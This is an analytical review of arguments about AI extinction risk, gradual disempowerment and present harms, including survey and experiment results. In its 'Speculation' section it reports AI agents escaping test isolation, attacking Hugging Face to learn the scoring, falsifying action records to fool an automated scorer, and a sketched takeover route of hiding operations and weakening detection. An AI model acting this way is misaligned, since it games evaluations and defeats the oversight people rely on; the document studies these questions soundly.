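More recently, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". The evidence is an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. If Korman is right, developers who worry less about superintelligence should have better security. One breach cannot show this, because haste or cost-cutting could equally have caused it.

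### Fixing human failings instead

Another common argument is that AI could be dangerous but that studying superintelligence doesn't merit much effort. Swoboda and colleagues call it the argument from human frailty, which includes ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness in both individuals and organisations. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail somewhere, for example if a designer gives a system careless instructions or a terrorist misuses it. Reducing such failings would therefore reduce the risk. Societies have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

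Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, made a similar case within days of Coxon's resignation. He treats risk as R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what it could destroy, and V is how vulnerable that thing is. He points out that the hazard in the usual stories is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon rather than "AI". If such a virus is possible, somebody may eventually make one without AI's help. He therefore finds it strange that people are alarmed about AI rather than about weak public health institutions or the lack of nuclear disarmament.

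Benthall is right that those institutions deserve more money. But his formula does not justify worrying less about AI, because anything that makes an engineered virus more likely this decade increases H. If the virus instead arrived twenty years later, health agencies would have that extra time to prepare.

The general argument fails at its last step. Better institutions might reduce the risk, and we might want them for other reasons, but people may still need to study takeover scenarios to learn which institutional failings matter. A regulator cannot call a safety test careless until someone has worked out how an AI system might cheat on it. Benthall's own recommendations include research on takeover, done by social scientists instead of AI companies. In response to the fear that AI agents might come to dominate humanity, he wants researchers to study who would pay the agents' running costs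 and whether people could sabotage their supplies of energy and components.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that every route to disaster requires a human failing. Several research groups, unaware of one another, might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. If a defender counts the lack of coordination as a failing too, then every technological accident comes from human frailty, and advice to reduce frailty is no longer a practical guide. People may also be unable to correct their failings in time, and if a superintelligence did take control, there might be no second chance.

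Pinker was blunter in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), arguing that if a doomsday computer would be a threat, people should not build one. Richards and colleagues similarly expect many chances to intervene, since AI depends on people for its power stations, chips and raw materials. Swoboda and colleagues think such chances would help little once a superintelligence exists, because it would be better than people at planning and persuasion and could prepare for attempts to switch it off. They put more hope in acting beforehand. That would require developers to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and their competitors to agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

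### Speculation

In the reply about late checkpoints, a superintelligence has whatever abilities it needs to defeat them. Pinker objects to this way of reasoning. His November essay opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI system cures most diseases, ends poverty and then exterminates humanity because people have become an impediment. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) highlights in a mock scorecard in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. She also notes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

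Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, had already stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". One of his reasons is that they treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. For example, a system that had read every paper on a disease would still need trials to find out whether its new drug worked.

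Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that newer models are more intelligent than older ones and will at some point be more intelligent than people. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, so it is reasonable to talk about general ability. He then reviews Pinker's predictions. In 2022, when language models could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger ones would not overcome such failures. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

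This record is a good reason not to rely on Pinker's judgment of what AI won't be able to do. It does not refute his point about experiments, which matter less in mathematics than in medicine or war. But a system could cause a catastrophe without being omniscient. It would only have to be better than its opponents at whatever decided the conflict, and it could hire people to run experiments.

A separate objection concerns the probabilities given for extinction. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp distinguish probabilities based on counting from those based on opinion. We can flip a coin many times and count the heads, but nobody can count how often superintelligence has destroyed a civilisation, so researchers ask experts for their opinions and report the answers as percentages.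 Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. By this distinction, their answers are opinions, and the survey's wording includes futures in which everyone survives but has lost control.

Müller and Spielkamp especially criticize multiplying such opinions by the value of countless future generations. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss L is infinite, the expected loss p × L is infinite for any probability p above zero, so evidence that p is small makes no difference. This is a good objection to infinite stakes, but the case for worrying about AI does not depend on them. If Hubinger's figure of 10% were right, the expected loss among people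 alive today would be about 800 million lives. If the true figure were one in a million, it would be about 8,000, and many other problems would deserve more attention. The disagreement is therefore about p, and people who call it negligible have no frequency data to support their estimate either.

Ball objects to the framing more than to the numbers, but he also complains that journalists barely asked where the numbers came from. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that politics and culture have few resources for challenging it. He is right that training a language model does not make someone an authority on epidemics or armies. But that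 means we should ask better-qualified experts, and their answer might still be frightening.

Recent events bear on the part of Ball's and Pinker's complaint that says nothing real supports the fear. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

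In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) recommends a response by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. Seth thinks the incident showed that companies must greatly improve how they test and isolate AI systems, but he objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as "secret AI civilizations". In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who have largely treated such incidents as an alignment crisis.

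Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was far more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months before, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In *the hugging face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes how the rest of a takeover could happen. Agents might keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit newer models to it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. If the company then handed them more of its work, and governments came to depend on the same models, the agents could take power. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. Her 50% figure is hard to check, though, because nobody knows how far away a takeover is.

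For AI to cause extinction in this way, systems would have to pursue aims nobody gave them, hide it, seek lasting power and overcome everyone who tried to stop them. The July incident is strong evidence that current agents can do the first of these, together and on a large scale. There is also some evidence of concealment, since Cotra reports that agents tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the automated scorer. But the aim was a passing grade, and Cotra acknowledges that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. The incident fits what METR (2026) had reported in June, which was that agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks, but that METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps towards long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

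We therefore cannot use an incident like this to work out whether the chance of extinction is 10% or one in a million, but it does change what counts as speculation. In 2023 Richards and colleagues could contrast documented harms with a hypothetical loss of control. Loss of control over a group of agents is now a documented harm with a victim, so critics who want to start from real events have to include it.

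### Industry interest

Alexander lists three popular stories about why AI companies would warn people about their own products. The warnings might advertise how powerful the products are, divert the press from nearer harms, or persuade governments to ban everyone except a few trusted firms. Müller and Spielkamp make a subtler argument that doesn't require anyone to lie. They say that worrying about superintelligence does a company no harm in the near term, because profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the company's safety research makes it look responsible, and it avoids answering for the harm it does now.

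Müller and Spielkamp also describe how money spreads the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good), had given $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. Extinction is also a convenient subject for politicians, because everyone opposes it. Müller and Spielkamp call this an illusion of neutrality, since it lets politicians avoid harder arguments about who should have power over AI and who is harmed by it.

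The standard reply is that a motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. A motive does make someone a less reliable witness, but Alexander shows that a good deal of the testimony remains when we ignore witnesses who stand to gain. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he worked outside the technology industry.

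This is strong evidence against a plot but weaker evidence against Müller and Spielkamp's argument, because a company can sincerely believe something and still promote it more loudly when that is convenient. Their claim that the warnings cost companies nothing has held up less well. The slowdown that some company leaders now propose would cost their companies money, and already in 2024 Newsom justified his veto partly by the burden that a law on catastrophic risk might place on California's AI firms.

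Companies can also gain from reassuring people about AI. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI, in order to keep it unregulated. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried about extinction and runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave few people on either side of the debate.

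Müller and Spielkamp make a better point when they object that both enthusiasts and pessimists treat superintelligence as certain to arrive, which leaves citizens to discuss how to align it and never whether anyone should build it. That criticism is fair to make of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said the company is confident it knows how to build general intelligence, but not of people who ask for a pause.

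Their own programme starts from rights and democratic participation. It includes tools for assessing how an AI system affects people's fundamental rights, research on election misinformation, and investigations into data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. They say they take long-term risks seriously and want "robust guardrails" for an uncertain future. But none of the work they list would reveal that agents in a company's test had begun to cooperate against its rules, because somebody would have to inspect the laboratory to find that out.

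### Successors to humanity

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, looks beyond financial motives to what some people in the industry hope for. Torres, a philosopher, uses "digital eugenics" to mean the aim of replacing biological humans with digital beings. This could be done either by copying human minds onto computers or by building AI systems that are entirely separate from us and letting them inherit the world, an idea that Torres says has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley.

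Someone who counts digital beings as humanity's heirs could regard a world with thriving machines and no people as a success. Such a person might campaign against a superintelligence that turned everything into paper clips, yet accept one that replaced us with something more impressive. Their campaign would sound the same as one to protect human beings until the two aims conflicted.

Torres's evidence that people hold this view is real but anecdotal. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Vox that he meets many people in AI who believe it would be good to "wipe out people". In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". The investor Peter Thiel hesitated at length when a *New York Times* columnist asked whether the human race should survive. But Thiel eventually said yes, and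 Torres does not think he favours replacing people with separate AI systems.

These examples don't show how common the view is, least of all among people who warn about extinction. Altman comes closest to both holding the view and giving the warning. He signed the 2023 extinction statement and signed up with a company that proposed to preserve his brain so that someone could later upload his mind. But a man who wants to live on in a computer expects to survive the procedure. Torres argues that he would not, because the copy would be a different person. If so, Altman is mistaken about personal identity rather than indifferent to human survival. Coxon and Hubinger describe the death of all humans as the catastrophe itself, and people who look forward to our replacement have less reason to warn about it. The charge probably applies to a small part of the movement, but it does give governments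 a good reason to ask whether any plan to protect "humanity's future" includes the people alive now and their children.

### The Promethean gap

Mudd notices the same hopes, but her conclusion is less comfortable for critics of extinction talk. She starts with a *New York Times* editorial from September, which cited postwar efforts to control nuclear weapons as reassuring and said that society can restrain a dangerous invention "once it decides to". Mudd asks what has to happen before a society decides. She turns to the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that technology had opened a gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine. He called this the Promethean gap. We may know that a chain of events could kill everyone and still feel almost nothing about it.

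A larger catastrophe can be harder to fear than a smaller one. Most people can imagine the death of one child, Mudd writes, but a thousand dead children become a statistic. People can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud and a pandemic as hospitals and morgues, but for loss of control over a superintelligence they have only probabilities and talk of alignment failures. The rewards are much easier to imagine because the people building AI vividly describe cured diseases, abundance and even immortality.

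Anders thus gives humanists a reason of their own to take catastrophe more seriously. The distraction argument assumes that extinction gets more than its share of attention. If Anders is right, people sympathize more readily with identifiable victims of present harms, such as a family that wrongly loses its benefits, whatever the headlines are about. His argument also weakens the case for dismissing extinction because it sounds preposterous, since a danger of that size would sound preposterous whether it was real or imaginary. For the same reason, his argument gives us grounds to distrust our lack of fear, but no evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

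## Theories that join everyday harms to catastrophe, and where the two still conflict

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about existential risk "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, and that hers were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites this as a notable example of how people separate everyday harms from existential risk. She thinks this is a mistake, because manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs could be the early stages of a catastrophe. Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If either theory is right, humanist critics who work on ordinary harms are also working on existential risk.

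### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe what they call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. People could lose power this way without anyone seizing it, whereas in most stories about loss of control, an AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they need people. Employers need workers, so they pay them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and they need most of the population to obey without constant force. A culture needs living people to pass it on, so customs that ruin their followers tend to die out.

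AI removes the need for people wherever it does the work better or more cheaply. Managers and officials then come under pressure to use it, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't, even if nobody wishes anyone harm. Economic growth, which used to require healthy, educated people, can now continue without them. People would normally use one institution to repair another, for example by electing a government that restrains employers. But if AI has also made the government less dependent on its citizens, it may no longer respond to them.

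Imagine a country where many people work in insurance. One insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI agents and cuts its premiums by a fifth, and its competitors have to do the same or lose customers. The handlers look for other office jobs, but other offices are replacing people too, so wages fall. Shareholders do well, and everyone pays less for insurance.

The handlers' union then closes, and so does the local newspaper its members used to buy. People spend more evenings with AI companions and read AI-written news, and the companies that make these products keep whatever holds attention. Children who have never met an adult whose work anyone needed find it natural that machines run things.

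The state changes as well. Most of its revenue now comes from a few AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Ministers let AI systems draft the laws because the drafts are better. Elections continue, but a strike no longer threatens anybody. When a party promises to bring back human claims handlers, the treasury warns that the AI companies would move abroad and take the tax revenue with them. Most voters now live on benefits funded by that revenue, so they, like everyone else in the story, act sensibly when they reject the party.

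Governments that rely on oil revenue already show part of this pattern, since they can ignore taxpayers. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that were sound beforehand can survive the loss of one incentive, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

People delegate decisions all the time and can usually change the rules or take the job back, so handing decisions to machines is not in itself disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates how much influence people have now from the chance that they lose it permanently. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the surgeon but will regain it on waking. In the insurance country, people still have plenty of influence in the early years, but their chance of keeping it is already falling. They might stay numerous and prosperous throughout. The result would be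 an existential catastrophe only if no realistic way of restoring their influence remained.

### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, superintelligence could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks of existential catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a series of events that are bad in total. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but significant in total.

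The two hypotheses differ in their causes and in how the damage spreads. In a decisive catastrophe, a single misaligned superintelligence gains access to nearly every system people depend on, growing stronger as it does. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many AI systems. Each damages one part of society, which makes the other parts more fragile.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers can get into household devices, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another or the authorities, so the blackouts lead to riots, and governments busy with their own riots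 cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the earlier damage, the world might have recovered from the same attack within weeks.

Both theories describe slow change, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario people would see more and more things break, while in the insurance country services may improve every year even as people matter less. A government that monitored only breakdowns would miss the second kind of change.

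Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators do. She also wants safety researchers to give the two kinds of risk equal attention. She shows that accumulative risk deserves some attention, but whether it deserves an equal share depends on how likely each kind is, which she does not estimate.

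### Would anyone notice and stop it?

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. Although the pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, it does little to show that the world cannot recover, since connections also spread help and several countries had vaccines within a year.

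Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She answers that the world is this complicated and a theory should reflect that. But a regulator would need to know how much distrust or unemployment is dangerous, and she leaves those thresholds for others to set. Until someone does, almost any bad news could count as a sign of approaching collapse.

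Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include only feedback that makes things worse. In both, people watch their own decline and do nothing, whereas in history people have often fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers later attacked threshing machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. He also thinks the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions that they are unlikely to reach the same outcome.

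This makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely. But the examples also support Kulveit and colleagues. Power looms spread despite resistance, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios could not make shows without them. AI would remove that leverage, so resistance has its best chance early, while employers and governments still need people. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI may itself set off major social conflict.

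A more basic doubt is whether everybody would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical blog post, argues that people will still own capital when they no longer earn wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. The owners will also shape culture because they buy it. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies will have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are losing it. The post therefore considers extreme concentration of power more likely. Its rough guess is that, if researchers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

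This is a strong objection to the claim about all humans, but it would not reassure most of them. The claims handlers own little capital, and it matters little to them whether a machine or a distant billionaire runs the country. A single measure of human influence also omits how that influence is divided among people, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges, and no humanist critic could accept that omission. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them, so small shareholders would be relying on a government that no longer needed them.

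The post also argues that the convincing versions of the theory need either misaligned AI or concentrated power. That depends on what "aligned" means. If each insurer's agents do what that insurer wants, they are aligned in the usual sense, but the competition that squeezes people out continues. Only systems aligned with everyone's interests would stop it, which again raises Leo's question of who chooses the values (paragraph 107 of his encyclical).

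Voters could step in, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) gives a reason to think that people could keep their votes and still change little with them. Governments tend to neglect problems that have serious consequences but attract little notice. Each time a decision bypasses human judgement, the institution gets worse at exercising it, until nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge the machine.

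*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about slow harms. A sudden takeover might leave no time to react, but people can study a slow harm as it develops and respond with better knowledge, and better AI, than they have today. On this view, it makes sense to put off most work on slow harms and concentrate on takeover now.

History supports both sides. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Governments have also known about climate change for decades, yet global emissions have kept rising. The ozone problem was easier to solve because only a few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes, whereas nearly everybody burns fossil fuels and any country that gives them up first bears a cost. Gradual disempowerment looks more like climate change, because a company or country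 that keeps people in charge may fall behind those that don't. It is also harder to measure. Usage records can give some idea of whether chatbot users are giving up their own judgement, but there is no comparable measure for a government ministry. Waiting is reasonable only if somebody develops the measurements in the meantime and people keep the power to act on them.

### Reform and resilience first

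Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose a research programme that might help people keep that power. They are founding a non-profit organisation, STABL, and explain its outlook with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organisational habit, that slow its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that expectation, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take only the bottlenecks seriously and defend existing professions and procedures against change. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

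Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years. They accept the sceptic's reply and then ask how to make trials faster. Kapoor and Narayanan had already set out the idea of bottlenecks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet there, and used "normal" to include technologies that change almost everything.

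In their programme, alignment is only one of many defences. They want institutional reform and a central role for resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Resilience is the ability to keep working after damage. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is better off whether a criminal, a faulty update or an escaped AI agent has taken down its network. People can support this work without agreeing on how likely extinction is, and it would weaken most of the links in Kasirzadeh's scenario. It would do less against a superintelligence, which could plan around such backups.

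Like people who expect rapid change, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They want to measure progress towards that automation to give society early warning. But most existing tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which is wise because such findings can go out of date within months.

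If agents start to pass, bottlenecks will offer less protection inside AI companies, which could automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. Bottlenecks would remain elsewhere, but some of them also give people a say. An official who has to approve a drug trial slows it down, but she can also refuse it. Removing her role to save six months would also remove a little human influence, and on Kulveit's theory competition will favour such reforms. Kapoor and colleagues therefore need a way to tell a useless delay from a veto worth keeping. Humanist critics could help because they have thought hard about which decisions people should keep.

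### Counting lives

Even if everyday harms can lead to catastrophe, governments still have to divide limited money between them. Suppose that a research programme would cut the chance of human extinction over the next ten years by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the number it spares in expectation is

0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000.

Suppose a government could fund a programme of extinction research with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone alive today, which averages out at 8.2 million lives. The same money could instead prevent 100,000 deaths for certain by fixing faulty hospital software. A government that simply counts lives should choose the extinction research. This calculation includes only people already alive, so the case for putting extinction first need not rest on future generations.

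The assumed reduction of 0.1 is the weak point, because it is even harder to estimate than the chance of extinction. If the true reduction were a hundred times smaller, the programme would spare an expected 82,000 people, and the government should fix the software instead.

A defender of dignity has another objection, which would hold even if the 0.1 were exact. Adding up lives can override people's rights, just as adding up pleasure did in Tasioulas's Roman arena. If a government could get the same reduction by imprisoning fifty AI researchers who had broken no law, comparing totals would justify this, because fifty ruined lives are very few beside 8.2 million. But the researchers have a right not to be locked up, and on this view the total does not cancel it. The government could still pass a law against dangerous research and apply it to everyone.

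Dignity therefore limits how a government may reduce the risk, but the risk still matters. Reducing your chance of dying this decade by one in a thousand is worth something, and everyone alive would get the same reduction. When no option violates anyone's rights, as when a foundation divides its budget, a defender of dignity has less reason to ignore how many people each option would help. Some would still help a man about to lose his home because of a faulty benefits decision before slightly improving everyone's odds of survival.

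Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the most important moral priorities, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If humanity's survival would lead to another 100 billion lives, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points would add 100 million lives to the expected total, and many longtermists assume far larger future populations. With numbers this large, present harms matter mostly for their effects on the future.

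Longtermism also changes the comparison between extinction and a disaster that kills nearly everyone. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 8.1 billion dead and 82 million alive. If we count only people alive today, the deaths of those 82 million would make the disaster about 1% worse. A longtermist would consider their deaths a greater loss than the first 8.1 billion, because the survivors could have rebuilt. Kasirzadeh suggests that such commitments help explain the rift between the two research communities, since people who study ethical risks may find them wrong or irrelevant. Those researchers can reject longtermism, but they still have to answer the argument from 8.2 million living people.

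### Fast automation and handover

Suppose a company builds AI agents that can do most office work and wants to sell them to every employer within two years. It has convinced every inspector that the agents follow instructions, cannot copy themselves and shut down on request. Someone who puts preventing extinction first has little reason to object, and may even be pleased if a careless competitor would otherwise take the market. A humanist critic would want to slow the sales until the displaced workers had something worthwhile to do and some bargaining power left.

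Better technical control would not settle this disagreement, because the humanist already accepts that the agents are under control. Kulveit and colleagues would probably side with the humanist, even though they write about existential risk. The humanist therefore disagrees with the extinction-focused framing much more than with people who also count a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues would ask what the delay was for. They think slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

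The other choice is whether to let a well-meaning superintelligence take charge permanently. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites an estimate by one writer, Ruxandra Teslo, that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community believes humanity should do this. Williams adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the general public.

There is a serious case for handing control to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and warns that refusing to give control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. If the main aim is to prevent extinction, the safest option might be rule by an AI that is wiser than any government and also guards against nuclear war and engineered plagues.

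Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reacts against that future. He recalls a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written, and a friend who spent a couple of days prompting Claude and got a world record in a computer game he had never raced. He also quotes Scott Alexander, who wrote that if a superintelligence were godlike in intelligence and benevolence, people should just ask it to "arrange the universe as you see fit". Nothing goes wrong in any of these cases, but each lacks somebody's own effort. On Tasioulas's view of well-being, people could be worse off in a perfectly run universe than in a badly run one in which they had a part.

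People who worry about extinction can oppose handover too. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only less doomed alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Many humanist critics could support that, so the two sides would have to disagree only if somebody built it.

If somebody put a well-meaning AI in charge, much would depend on whether people could take back control. A humanist might tolerate an AI administration that voters could dismiss, as people tolerate central banks. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would end self-government even if it never made a mistake. If it turned out not to be well-meaning, nobody could correct the error, which should worry someone who fears extinction at least as much as it worries a humanist.

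## What surveys, experiments and counts of research papers show

If talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, people should care less about those harms after hearing it. Experiments have tested this fairly directly. If research on extinction risk competes with research on present harms, work on one should take money, people or influence from the other. The evidence on this is weaker, because the two teams that studied it measured how far apart the research communities are, and communities can be far apart without competing.

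### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

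In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To make the headlines differ in subject but not in writing quality, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

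Everyone then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem, or to be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined several things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

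The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction a few would look significant by chance.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
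| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
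| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Distraction would lower the ratings of immediate harm. Those ratings rose in six of the seven comparisons, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. The exception was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so it deserves some attention. But the fall did not reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points. The third study alone makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, based on a calculation from its unadjusted P value of 0.45.

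Participants in the third study, including those who had just read about extinction, also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. Oddly, they expected the two kinds of harm to have about the same impact, even though one of them is the end of humanity. The ten-point scale may have left little room to rate extinction above other serious harms. We would also expect this result from Anders's Promethean gap.

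Extinction headlines therefore seem to reduce readers' concern about present harms little, if at all. The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

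### What five headlines cannot show

Every participant answered questions about present harms, regardless of what they had read, so the questionnaire itself reminded them of those harms. Newspaper readers get no such reminder. If an editor puts a warning about extinction on the front page and drops a story about a faulty benefits system, readers who never hear about the system cannot demand a fix. They might still tell a pollster that unfair software is a serious problem.

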